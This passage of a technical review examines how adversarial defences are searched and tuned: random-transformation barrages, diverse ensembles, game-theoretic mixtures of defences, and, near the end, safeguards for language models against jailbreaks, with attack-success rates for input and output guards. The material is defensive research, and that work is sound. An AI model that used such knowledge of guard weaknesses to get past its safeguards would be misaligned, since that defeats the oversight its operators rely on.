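where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best robust accuracy so far is 50%. One candidate has a predicted score of 51% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and another has a predicted score of 48% with an uncertainty of 6 points. Their expected improvements are 1.1 and 1.5 points. The search tries the second, because it has a better chance of being much better than 50%.

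*Omni* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant called the tree-structured Parzen estimator. It splits the configurations already tried into the best 10% to 25% and the rest, and estimates how common each setting is in each group. It then tries a configuration whose settings are common in the best group and rare in the other.

Bayesian optimisation in this form maximises a single number, so a designer who also cares about accuracy on unaltered inputs can make that accuracy a constraint. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, an early search over the settings of adversarial training. They maximised robustness while limiting the loss of accuracy to a fixed amount, and found that robustness depended on the settings in such a complicated way that no single choice worked everywhere.

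The evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II keeps the goals separate and returns a Pareto front:

1. Train a random population of P configurations and score each on every goal.
2. Sort them into layers. One configuration beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The first layer contains the configurations that nothing beats, the second contains those that nothing beats once the first layer is gone, and so on.
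3. Pick parents, preferring earlier layers and, within a layer, configurations with few close neighbours. This keeps the front spread out.
4. Mix the parents' settings, change some at random, and train and score the P new configurations.
5. Keep the best P of the old and new configurations by the same criteria, and return to step 3.

Running G generations takes P × G trials. Neither method is necessary if the ensemble members already exist and only the probability of drawing each one remains to be chosen, because linear programming can find those probabilities directly.

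### What a search costs

A search costs the number of configurations it tries, N, times the cost of training and attacking one. For a rough estimate, count gradient computations. Training on D images for E epochs (passes through the data) takes E × D of them, and adversarial training with a k-step attack multiplies this by k + 1. Attacking I test images with s steps, each averaged over r random draws, takes I × s × r. The total is

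N × [ E·D·(k + 1) + I·s·r ]

Thirty epochs of seven-step adversarial training on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take 12 million gradient computations. Attacking 1,000 test images for 100 steps adds 100,000, less than 1%. But if the defence is randomised and breaking it takes 1,000 steps with 10 random draws per step, the attack needs 10 million, almost as many as the training. Training and attacking 100 such configurations would take 2.2 billion.

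Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tried every configuration in a small search space. The 19,208 configurations took about 50,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), or 2.6 hours each. The networks trained first on ordinary images and then on adversarial examples. Allowing different learning rates, momentum and batch sizes in the two phases increased the number of configurations from 320 to 2,560. On average, this lowered the best configuration's adversarial error by only 5% in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 47.5%. The paper's headline reduction of up to 43% comes from a comparison that includes poor settings for the first phase.

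Most searches use shorter training, fewer images or weaker attacks because full-length trials would take too much compute. These shortcuts are harmless if they change the scores without changing the ranking.

Shorter training works well when early results predict later ones. Successive halving, for example, might train 64 configurations for one epoch, the better 32 for two, the best 16 for four, and so on until one configuration trains for 64. That takes 448 epochs, compared with 4,096 for training all of them fully, but it risks dropping configurations that learn slowly and end up better. Skipping training altogether is even riskier. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) tested 15 quick scores meant to predict a network's accuracy without training it. Their correlation with robust accuracy fell as the attack became harder.

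Testing on fewer images makes measured robust accuracy noisier. With 200 images and a true robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If a search tested 100 such configurations, each on its own 200 images, the best would score about 59% by chance. Testing every configuration on the same images removes some of this noise from the comparison. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) trains a small network to predict a design's robust accuracy from measurements on few images, then corrects it with measurements on many.

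How much a weaker attack changes the ranking of networks depends on how they were trained. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024), a one-step attack and PGD ranked 6,466 adversarially trained network designs almost identically on CIFAR-10, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. For the ordinarily trained networks in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), the correlation was only 0.487. Their rankings also differed more between types of attack than between perturbation limits for the same attack, so a search probably loses less by lowering the limit than by switching attacks.

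Mendes and colleagues use the agreement between attacks to save computation. Their search can test a configuration with one-step adversarial training before running PGD training, which takes more computation. This made tuning up to 2.1 times as fast, but the method is much less safe when some candidates mask their gradients.

### Tuning a barrage of random transformations

Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) in 2019. BaRT applies a random series of distortions to each image before classifying it. Raff and colleagues reported that it had 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet. In the most thorough test of a searched defence, Sitawarin and colleagues re-examined that evaluation, then searched for the strongest defence of this type and attacked it.

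The defence makes n differently distorted copies of the image, by default 20. For each copy it draws S transformations from a pool of K in random order, decides at random whether to apply each one, and draws its strength. A single network classifies every copy, and the defence averages the predicted probabilities:

g(x) = (1/n) Σ σ( f( t(x; θᵢ) ) )

Here t(x; θᵢ) is the image x distorted using the random choices θᵢ, f gives the network's class scores, and σ turns the scores into probabilities. The defence is in effect an ensemble whose members share one network and differ only in how they distort the image.

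A defence can look robust because the attack on it approximates gradients poorly. Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues attacked it using the gradients of small networks trained to imitate the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and allowed changes of up to 16/255. The attack with imitated gradients left 52.3% accuracy, compared with 36.5% for an attack that ignored the transformations when computing gradients and 25.2% for one that used exact gradients wherever they existed. The imitation networks could move image content by only about ten pixels, far too little to imitate cropping a picture 224 pixels wide.

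Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version from 33 transformations: seven kinds of added noise, four blurs, eight colour changes, two edge filters, three kinds of lossy compression, five geometric changes such as cropping and flipping, and four stylistic changes such as sharpening. They replaced steps such as rounding with smooth versions so that an attacker could compute exact gradients for the whole defence.

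Bayesian optimisation tuned one number between 0 and 1 for each transformation, which was either its strength or, if it had no strength setting, the probability of applying it. A value of zero removed the transformation. The researchers chose K and S by hand because their search method didn't support whole-number settings.

Each trial required a new network, because a network has to be trained on the distortions it will face, and new settings change those distortions. To save time, each trial used 20% of the Imagenette training images, or 10% for CIFAR-10, and trained for fewer epochs than the final defence. It then attacked only 200 images, for 100 steps with 10 draws per step. That takes 200,000 gradient computations, 50 times fewer than attacking 1,000 images for 1,000 steps with the same number of draws.

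Even so, one Imagenette trial took almost an hour on a GPU. A search took about two days on two GPUs. It ran for at most 160 trials, and could end after 80 if the last 40 had brought no improvement. The researchers ran several searches, first to choose which transformations to keep and then to tune them. The final Imagenette defence draws 14 of 18 transformations for each copy, which allows about 270 trillion ordered selections.

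The tuned defences had the following accuracies:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Imagenette, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Baseline | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

The baseline attack is PGD with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient of the loss over random draws. The new attack averages the network's class scores first, then tries to raise the score of the strongest wrong class relative to the right one. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, which tend to transfer better between draws, and combines several momentum terms, which carry over the direction of earlier steps and smooth out noise. On Imagenette, accuracy under the attack was 51% without momentum, 23% with momentum but without the new loss, and 6% with all three changes.

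AutoAttack was the weakest attack, even though it is the standard benchmark and averaged its gradients over 10 random draws. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which may just be a lucky draw against a random defence. Even so, 77.3% of images were never misclassified during the attack. AutoAttack's special mode for random defences was even weaker than its standard mode.

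The baseline attack showed no obvious sign of failure. Running it for 800 steps instead of 200 lowered accuracy only from 73.4% to 71.7%, and using 20 draws per step instead of 5 didn't lower accuracy at all. An evaluator who increased both until the result levelled off would have overestimated the defence's accuracy by about 65 percentage points.

Errors of this size would make a search select the wrong defence. In Sitawarin and colleagues' strongest tests, an adversarially trained network had 37.1% robust accuracy on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10, much higher than the random transformations on both data sets. A search that scored the random transformations with AutoAttack would still select them over the network on both. With the baseline attack, it would select them only on Imagenette.

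The search used a shortened version of the new attack, which helps only partly. Without momentum, that attack left 80.1% accuracy after 50 steps, 63.8% after 200 and 51.7% after 800. A score after 100 steps therefore partly measures how long a configuration delays the attack. Maximising that score may select distortions that make the gradients noisy instead of ones that make adversarial examples rare.

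Other results in the paper fit this explanation. A version of BaRT that the search had not tuned, limited to differentiable transformations, had 26.1% accuracy after 40 steps of a baseline-type attack, while the tuned defence had 82.3% after 50 steps. The two also differ in their networks and transformations, so tuning may not account for the whole difference. The paper doesn't give the untuned version's accuracy under the new attack, so it's unclear how much real robustness the search added.

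Combining the transformations also seems to have mainly slowed the attack. When Sitawarin and colleagues used each of the seven groups alone, a 200-step attack reduced accuracy to 0% for four of them, 0.8% for geometric changes, 3.6% for compression and 8.4% for noise. Against the combined defence, the new attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its success levelled off.

That slowness also hindered adversarial training. The researchers trained the tuned defence on examples from 50 steps of their attack, already five times the usual number. On Imagenette, robust accuracy rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 29.9% to 41.3%, still below the 45.3% of ordinary adversarial training without random transformations. Training with 1,000 steps might work better, but it required too much compute to try.

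### Choosing members far from the expected target

Three other search experiments report more encouraging results, but all assume an attacker who knows less. They are *Omni*, *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), and Zimmer and Karame's search for defences against two kinds of black-box attack.

| Search | What it chooses | What it maximises | Cost | What the attacker has |
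|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu, Xia and colleagues | Ten settings per detector, and the members' weights | Accuracy, with members far from the best model | About nine hours per data set | Full access to a model outside the ensemble |
| Shu, Chen and colleagues | Three network designs | Performance on unaltered images | 0.2 GPU-days before final training | Full access to one of three members |
| Zimmer and Karame | Four training settings | Accuracy on unaltered images, and the lower of two robust accuracies | 100 configurations | Networks of their own, or 500 queries |

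Omni protects detectors for malware and network intrusions. Its designers assume that an attacker will target the single most accurate detector, so they build an ensemble from detectors that are as different from it as possible:

1. Search for accurate detectors with the tree-structured Parzen estimator, and keep every trained model in a pool.
2. Label the most accurate model the expected target and leave it out of the ensemble.
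3. From the rest, keep the models that are almost as accurate but whose settings are far from the target's.
4. Choose weights for these members with differential evolution, an algorithm that repeatedly mixes good solutions and keeps the improvements.

Each detector is a small neural network with ten settings, including layer sizes, learning rate and activation functions. The listed options multiply to about 800 billion configurations, although the paper reports roughly 10¹³. The distance between two models is the average difference over the ten settings. The difference is 0 or 1 for a categorical setting, and the gap divided by the setting's range for a numerical one.

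Shu, Xia and colleagues tested six attacks on five data sets covering network traffic, Android malware and malicious PDF files. The detectors averaged 93.4% accuracy before the attacks. Averaging the paper's 30 results for each defence gives these accuracies under attack:

| Defence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Ensemble picked at random from the pool | 48.2% |
| Distant members, equal weights | 62.9% |
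| Adversarial training | 64.2% |
| Distant members, tuned weights (Omni) | 74.8% |

The random ensemble was no better than a single model, so the selection of members mattered. Accuracy also tended to rise as the researchers increased the required distance from 0.1 to 0.9. One would expect this if adversarial examples transfer less well to detectors with different settings.

Distance between settings is an indirect measure of shared weakness, because two networks can differ in batch size and dropout rate and still fail on the same inputs. Adam and colleagues found that the angle between gradients predicted transfer almost perfectly in their MNIST experiments, and a search could measure that angle directly. The main results also require a distance of 0.9, which is extreme because, with ten equally weighted settings, nearly all of them must differ as much as their ranges allow.

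Tuning the weights accounts for 12 of the 25 points that Omni gains over no defence. The paper describes this step as maximising the ensemble's accuracy under attack, which seems inconsistent with its claim that Omni makes no assumptions about specific attacks. If the weights were fitted to the same kinds of attack used in the final test, the gain could be smaller against a new attack. The comparison with adversarial training also favours Omni, because that baseline only added a fixed batch of adversarial examples to the training data.

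The larger weakness is that Omni explicitly excludes attacks adapted to its ensemble, even though the ensemble makes the decisions under attack. It also does not claim that the ensemble would survive such an attack. An attacker who learns how Omni works can train a pool of detectors, pick distant ones in the same way and attack those.

### Searching for diverse architectures

Shu, Chen and colleagues search for ensembles whose members have different network designs. Their main search space has about 10²⁵ designs, so there are roughly 10⁷⁵ ways to choose the members of a three-network ensemble. Training even a small sample of these separately would take too long.

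They therefore train one large network, called a supernet, that contains every candidate design. Each training step picks one design at random and updates only its parameters, which it shares with many other designs. The method then learns a probability distribution that favours designs with a low loss on unaltered images. It draws ensembles from this distribution, estimates each one's loss using the shared parameters, and keeps the ensemble with the lowest estimate. In the main experiments it drew only five ensembles of three designs each. They then train the chosen designs from scratch for 600 epochs. The search time of 0.2 GPU-days doesn't include this training.

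The saving comes from paying the training cost once instead of N times:

one supernet training + N × (estimating one ensemble's loss)

In exchange, the ranking becomes much less reliable. To check it, Shu, Chen and colleagues trained ten designs separately and compared the estimated and true performance of the ensembles they could form:

| Members | Rank correlation | Overlap between the estimated and true top 30% |
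|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 7 | −0.12 | 25% |

They consider the estimates informative, but choosing at random would give an average overlap of about 30%, so the estimates are no better than chance at identifying the top ensembles. The estimates may still help to avoid poor ensembles, at least when ensembles have up to five members.

The search never runs an attack, so any robustness is a by-product. In the defence test, the attacker has full access to one randomly chosen member, and the whole ensemble then classifies the altered images. Shu, Chen and colleagues argue that this is realistic when a company has to publish only one of its models. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gave these results:

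| How the three members were chosen | Attacked member | Whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Same DARTS design, trained three times | 30.0% | 49.7% |
| Same ENAS design, trained three times | 31.7% | 51.0% |
| Earlier ensemble search | 35.0% | 53.8% |
| New search with adjustable diversity | 37.6% | 57.2% |

DARTS and ENAS are two earlier methods for finding a single good design. The new search scores 3.4 points higher than the earlier ensemble search and 6.2 points higher than the better repeated design. In every row, the whole ensemble is 19 to 20 points more accurate than the attacked member. Because this gap is nearly the same throughout, the search seems to have found members that are harder to attack individually rather than members that share fewer weaknesses.

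The lead also depends on the attack. Under PGD, three copies of the ENAS design kept 86.6%, slightly more than the new search's 85.4%. Neither figure measures how well the ensembles would do against an attacker with access to all three members.

### Tuning for two adversaries

Zimmer and Karame put robust accuracy into the search objective itself. Since low learning rates help against transferred attacks but hurt against attacks that query the model, their search looks for a compromise by maximising two goals:

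( accuracy on unaltered images, min(R_T, R_Q) )

R_T and R_Q measure robust accuracy under two attacks. R_T uses an attack created using ten other networks, and R_Q uses Square Attack with 500 queries. Each configuration is scored by the lower of the two, so it must resist both attacks to score well.

NSGA-II searched over the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, with 20 configurations in each of five generations. The first generation is random, so earlier results guided only 80 of the 100 trials. For an ensemble of seven, the 100 configurations require 700 trained networks. Zimmer and Karame ran the search for single networks and for ensembles, including some whose members trained on separate parts of the data. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a limit of 8/255, with adversarial training for comparison:

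| Defence | Unaltered images | Transferred attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven networks on the full data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five networks on separate data, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning helped the seven-member ensemble most clearly. With default settings, a transferred attack fooled it on practically every image. Tuning made it more resistant to transferred attacks but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 96% to 90%.

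The gain is less clear for the five networks trained on separate data. The paper's tables contain four measurements of this ensemble with default settings. Accuracy under transferred attacks ranged from 38% to 48%, which shows how noisy these scores are. The search maximised the lower of the two robust accuracies, which ranged from 38% to 45% across the same four measurements. The recommended configuration scored 44%, no better than the default's best measurements, although it resisted transferred attacks much better than the default.

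Adversarial training was more robust than every tuned defence against both attacks, by an average of 21 points. Zimmer and Karame recommend tuning because it takes less computation than adversarial training, which they note can take up to 40 GPU-hours per model. Their recommended settings shortened training from an average of 186 epochs to 41. But searching over 100 configurations takes more than 40 GPU-hours if training and attacking each one takes more than 24 minutes.

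The objective covers only attackers without access to the model's parameters, and the ten networks used for the transferred attack were trained with default settings. An attacker who knew the tuned settings could train networks more similar to the target. An attacker with the parameters would probably succeed on almost every image, since none of the tuned networks had adversarial training. In Sitawarin and colleagues' white-box tests, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0% robust accuracy at the same limit.

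## Choosing a random mixture of defences by solving a game

Zimmer and Karame's search returned configurations to use one at a time. When two configurations fail against different attacks, a defender can often do better by keeping both and drawing one at random for each input. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate the probability of drawing each defence. The method, GaME, uses existing defences without training anything new. Its first version, released in 2022, used a weaker set of defences.

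### The payoff table and the linear program

GaME starts from a list of defences and a list of attacks. The designer runs every attack, classifies the altered images with every defence, and enters the robust accuracy of defence i against attack j in a table as Rᵢⱼ. If the defender draws defence i with probability αᵢ, the best odds solve

maximise v

subject to: Σᵢ αᵢRᵢⱼ ≥ v for every attack j, Σᵢ αᵢ = 1, and every αᵢ ≥ 0

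The sum Σᵢ αᵢRᵢⱼ is the mixture's accuracy against attack j, so v is its accuracy against the most damaging attack in the table. The objective and constraints are linear in v and the αᵢ, so standard linear programming software finds the exact solution, usually very quickly.

Take two defences and, to begin with, only the first two attacks in this table:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
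| Defence A | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| Defence B | 70% | 20% | 25% |

Used alone, A guarantees 10% accuracy and B guarantees 20%. If the defender chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, accuracy in per cent is 70 − 60p under attack 1 and 20 + 60p under attack 2. As p grows, the first falls and the second rises, so worst-case accuracy is highest when they are equal, which is 45% at p = 5/12. Choosing A and B with equal probability would guarantee 40%.

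The attacker can also choose its odds. Using each attack half the time holds both A and B to 45%, so the defender cannot guarantee more than that with any odds. In every finite game of this kind, the most the defender can guarantee equals the least the attacker can hold it to, and the odds that achieve this for each side form a Nash equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues allowed every classifier and every attack, and could not show that their game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise. GaME gets one by restricting the game to a finite table.

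Suppose the attacker develops the joint attack, which targets both defences at once. The mixture's accuracy against it is 25 − 10p. A defender who keeps the old value of p gets 20.8%, compared with the earlier guarantee of 45%. Solving the game again with the new column lowers p to 1/14 and gives a guarantee of about 24%. Mixing now gains 4 points over using B alone, compared with 25 points before.

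Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, had earlier measured a small table of this kind. They trained three types of network on MNIST and made a one-step attack for each:

| Network | Attack on first | Attack on second | Attack on third | Best odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% | 27.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| Recurrent | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% | 66.5% |

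With the best odds, the mixture keeps about 29% against each attack. Equal odds guarantee about 25%, and the best single network 12%.

For adversarially trained versions of these networks, Sengupta and colleagues report that their mixture misclassified about 24% of images, against 20% for the best single network. That can't be the optimal mixture, because the program could match the 20% by giving the best network probability 1. Solving the game from their published table gives 16% for the optimal mixture, and equal probabilities give 23%, so the reported 24% is probably for equal probabilities. The strongest attack in that table ran on only 20 images, so one image changes each of its entries by 5 percentage points.

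Each attack in these tables targets a single network. *MTDeep* mixed three networks in one experiment and six in another. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that with so few models, an attacker who knows them may find one adversarial example that misleads them all. GaME addresses this by including joint attacks in the table.

### Voting groups and abstention

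GaME also lets the defender draw a group of up to n defences and combine their predictions by voting or averaging probabilities. Each group gets its own row in the table, and the linear program stays the same. With eight defences, the table has 36 rows if groups are limited to one or two defences, and 255 if they can be any size.

In a third version, the group returns the class with the most votes, but abstains and flags the image as adversarial if there is a tie for first place. With two members, any disagreement is a tie, so the attacker has to make both predict the same wrong class.

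Mahmood and colleagues count a flagged attack as a success for the defence and a flagged unaltered image as an error, so their robust accuracy means little without the accuracy on unaltered images.

### Filling the table

The list for CIFAR-10 has eight defences. Two are versions of Barrage of Random Transforms, and two are adversarially trained networks, one a ResNet and the other a vision transformer. The fifth is a wide ResNet adversarially trained with extra images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The sixth, Trash is Treasure, attacks the incoming image using one network and gives the result to a second network trained on such images. The last two are spiking networks, whose units send pulses. The list for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, has five defences.

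Ordinary attacks did poorly against several of these defences, so the researchers wrote new ones. MIME averages gradients over random draws and adds momentum. It fooled Trash is Treasure more than 70% of the time, whereas an earlier test that only averaged gradients succeeded at most 20% of the time. MAGE attacks several defences at once by following a weighted sum of their gradients, adjusting the weights as it goes. MAGE-D is for groups of defences that can abstain. If MAGE fails, MAGE-D takes a wrong answer that one member already gives and tries to push the other members towards it.

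One attack on each of the eight CIFAR-10 defences and two on each of the 28 pairs make 64 attacks, each on 1,000 images. For each attack, the researchers used 800 images to fill the table and kept 200 for testing. Every defence classifies every altered image once, for a total of 512,000 classifications. Larger voting groups require no further classifications because they can reuse the stored answers. Trash is Treasure is slow because it runs a 13-step attack before each answer. The researchers left out a version of Barrage of Random Transforms with ten transformations because attacking it took too much computation.

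To measure how well attacks transfer between the defences on CIFAR-10, the researchers took 1,000 images that every defence classified correctly and attacked each defence with the best available single-defence attack. In the 2022 version, the resulting images fooled the other defences 21.62% of the time on average.

This average combines very different results. Both adversarially trained networks correctly classified more than 99% of the images made to fool a barrage with one transformation, but that barrage correctly classified only 18.6% of the images made to fool the ten-transformation version. A low average is also only limited evidence for mixing. Adversarially trained networks resist most images made for weaker models, as Mądry and colleagues found, and adding a defence that is worse against almost every attack does little to improve a strong one. Mixing is useful when two defences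 each withstand the attack that works best against the other, as A and B did before the joint attack.

### How much the mixture gained

In the 2022 version, GaME without abstention raised robust accuracy from 45% to 63% on CIFAR-10 and from 11% to 24.5% on Tiny ImageNet. With abstention it reached 82.31% and 57.40%, but accuracy on unaltered images was lower.

The 2025 version added the diffusion-trained network. On CIFAR-10 this network alone kept 70% under the best individual attack on it, more than the whole 2022 mixture without abstention. The new comparison on CIFAR-10 was:

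| Defence | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-trained network alone | 96.3% | 70.0% |
| All eight defences voting | 96.6% | 57.9% |
| GaME with abstention | 89.1% | 88.0% |

The paper's headline gains of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on Tiny ImageNet come from comparing a version that can abstain with a system that must answer every time. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 8 points.

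Without abstention, the advantage nearly disappears on Tiny ImageNet. The best mixture without it averaged 49.30% across ordinary and robust accuracy, compared with 47.25% for the diffusion-trained network. The comparison also doesn't include a mixture that can abstain and chooses its defences with equal probability, so it doesn't show how much of the headline gain came from solving the game and how much from allowing abstention.

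In this test, calculated odds beat equal odds when neither method could abstain. With equal odds, adding defences could make the ensemble less robust. When groups of defences averaged their predicted probabilities on Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 26% with one defence per image to 18% with all five, possibly because confident wrong answers from weak members outweighed the other members' answers.

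Larger groups added little to GaME itself. On CIFAR-10, with each member casting one vote, raising the maximum group size from one to eight increased robust accuracy by only 0.5 points. With abstention, groups of two gave the best result on CIFAR-10, and groups of four on Tiny ImageNet.

### An attacker who chooses for each image

The linear program assumes that the attacker uses one attack, or one random mixture of attacks, for all images. A stronger attacker picks the most effective attack for each image. In the example with A and B, the mixture that guarantees 45% against attacks 1 and 2 falls to about 28% against this attacker, if each attack's success against each defence is independent of the other outcomes on the same image.

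A second version, Ada-GaME, chooses the odds with this attacker in mind. Let Rⁿᵢⱼ be the chance that defence i answers correctly on image n after attack j. The odds should then

minimise (1/N) Σₙ maxⱼ [ 1 − Σᵢ αᵢRⁿᵢⱼ ]

where N is the number of images. Dbouk and Shanbhag minimise the same kind of convex function when they choose sampling odds against a perfect attack, but here the maximum covers only the listed attacks. Mahmood and colleagues use gradient descent and stop when no step along the current gradient helps. A function with sharp folds can stop the search this way before it reaches the minimum. Adding one variable per image would turn the problem into a linear program with an exact solution.

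Against this attacker, the average of ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76% for the abstaining mixture and 57.55% for the best ensemble with equal odds. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 46.75% and 38.05%. Group size mattered more here. With one vote per member, going from one defence to eight raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.9 points.

Only the version of Ada-GaME that can abstain beat equal odds on both data sets. On Tiny ImageNet, the best ensemble with equal odds did better than every Ada-GaME mixture that could not abstain. Ada-GaME's search could have returned the same odds, so it may have stopped early, or the odds it found may have overfitted the 800 images. Ada-GaME also optimises only robust accuracy, so it may have lowered ordinary accuracy, which counts in the average.

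The researchers left single defences out of this comparison, arguing that these defences don't usually face this kind of attacker. That is a poor reason, since AutoAttack already tests single networks this way. Without single defences in the comparison, the results don't show that the mixture beats the diffusion-trained network against the stronger attacker.

### Attacks outside the table

The value v is guaranteed, up to sampling error, only against the attacks in the table. GaME uses 200 held-out images to test whether the odds work on new images, but the attacks are the same. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (2024) applies a similar game to classifiers that return a set of possible labels, which the attacker tries to enlarge. It compares the defender's table with one measured on test images, but it doesn't test new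 attacks either.

The omission matters most for large voting groups. No attack in GaME's table targets more than two defences, although up to eight may vote. The researchers stopped at pairs because larger joint attacks would take too much computation and because MAGE didn't work well on three or more models. A group of eight may therefore look robust only because the attack handles eight models poorly.

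A better attack can change the result completely. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, undefended networks that could abstain either classified correctly or flagged 83% of the images made by MAGE, but 0% of those made by MAGE-D. If the defender had listed only MAGE, the linear program's solution would have relied heavily on these networks.

An attacker who knows the odds can also attack the finished mixture directly. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that when the defender draws one member at a time, the attacker can compute the expected gradient exactly instead of estimating it from random draws. Before deployment, a designer could run this attack, add it as a new column and solve the program again, repeating until new attacks no longer lower v. In the example, one such round cut the guarantee from 45% to 24%. Each round needs another full set of adversarial images, and the final value still depends on how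 good the designer is at finding attacks.

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) used their own attacks to test two related systems, MTDeep and StratDef. StratDef selects member models to reduce the transfer of attacks between them, then optimises the probability of using each one. The attackers didn't know they faced a mixture. They trained four different types of model on the defence's answers and submitted only malware that fooled at least three of them.

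They then submitted each successful example 100 times. Against MTDeep, the examples succeeded every time on all three data sets, so the random draw gave no protection. This could happen if the game's solution put all its weight on one model, or if the models shared the same weaknesses. Against StratDef, the examples succeeded on average 95% of the time on one set of Android malware, 65% on another and 53% on Windows malware.

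StratDef was also the hardest to evade overall with transferred examples, which succeeded less than 1% of the time on the second Android set. Attacks that changed a file step by step, using only the detector's outputs, were much more effective. On the same set, they evaded the tested defences 90% of the time on average, including some that transferred examples had hardly ever evaded.

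## Search experiments on language-model safeguards

Searching over safeguards for a language model rarely requires training, because the model and the safeguards usually exist already. The designer chooses which safeguards to run, in what order, and with what instructions and thresholds. Most of these choices are discrete, so the search can't follow a gradient from one configuration to a better one. When nothing is trained, nearly all the computation in a trial goes to generating answers under attack and judging them. The designer also has to account for refusals of harmless requests and for the delay that safeguards add to every answer.

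### Where safeguards act and what they cost

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) divides a protected system into six stages: safety training, input guards that block prompts, changes to the prompt, interventions while the model generates its answer, revision of the answer, and output guards that block answers. The paper's search covers input guards, prompt changes and output guards, because a company can add these without access to the model's parameters.

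The stage at which a safeguard runs affects both delay and false refusals. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 versions of nine safeguards, one at a time. A detector adds more delay when it reads the answer than when it reads only the prompt, because it has to wait for the model to finish. An input guard can save time, since the model never answers the prompts it blocks. Output guards make fewer false refusals, probably because they have more context. WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful exchanges, flagged more than 10% of a set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts when it read only the prompt, and less than 5% when it also read the answer.

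Combining such measurements into one score can produce odd rankings. Wang and colleagues use five measures: attack success, delay, memory, false refusals and the share of attacks that the safeguard itself lets through. They rescale each measure so that the worst safeguard gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average the five. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of the prompt and compares the answers, raised average attack success on Llama 3 from 23.7% to 30.3%. GuardReasoner, which reasons about the prompt before it decides, lowered it to 13.5%, the lowest of all the safeguards. But SmoothLLM's average score works out at 0.57 and GuardReasoner's at 0.51, because GuardReasoner is slow and needs a lot of memory. A search that maximised this score would therefore rank SmoothLLM above GuardReasoner, even though SmoothLLM made attacks more successful.

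### Tuning instructions and a filter with Optuna

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) searches a set of configurations small enough to test completely. The protected model is Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message, can include any combination of four safety snippets, two about jailbreaks and two about malware. A separate classifier estimates the probability that a prompt and its answer are harmful, and a filter based on this estimate has three modes. Four optional snippets and three modes give 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations.

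The names of the filter modes are misleading, because "strict" blocks less than "mild". "Mild" replaces an answer with a refusal if the estimated probability is at least 0.5, while "strict" does so only at 0.8 or above.

Abdulkadir tested every configuration on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts, or 7,200 prompts in all. The automatic search used Optuna, a software package that chooses each trial in light of earlier results, to minimise

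0.4 M + 0.4 J + 0.1 H + 0.1 T

M and J are the attack success rates for malware and jailbreaks, H is the share of harmless prompts that led to a flagged exchange, and T is the delay. All four are normalised. Optuna ran 24 trials with ten prompts from each set, which took 720 prompts. Rescoring the best five configurations on the full sets took another 750, for a total of 1,470.

The paper reports that Optuna matched the best results of the full grid with about a tenth of the evaluations and an eighth of the time. Including rescoring, it used about a fifth of the prompts. Most of the saving came from shorter tests, which cut the number of prompts by a factor of five, while running fewer trials only halved it. A random search might have done just as well. A random selection of 24 of the 48 configurations has a 97.5% chance of including at least one of the best five. Recognising which configurations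 are the best is harder, because with ten prompts per set a single answer changes a success rate by ten percentage points.

Averaging the grid results over the prompt snippets gives these approximate shares of exchanges that the classifier judged harmful:

| Filter | Malware requests | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% | 39% |
| "Strict" (0.8) | 47% | 92% | 28% |
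| "Mild" (0.5) | 44% | 90% | 23% |

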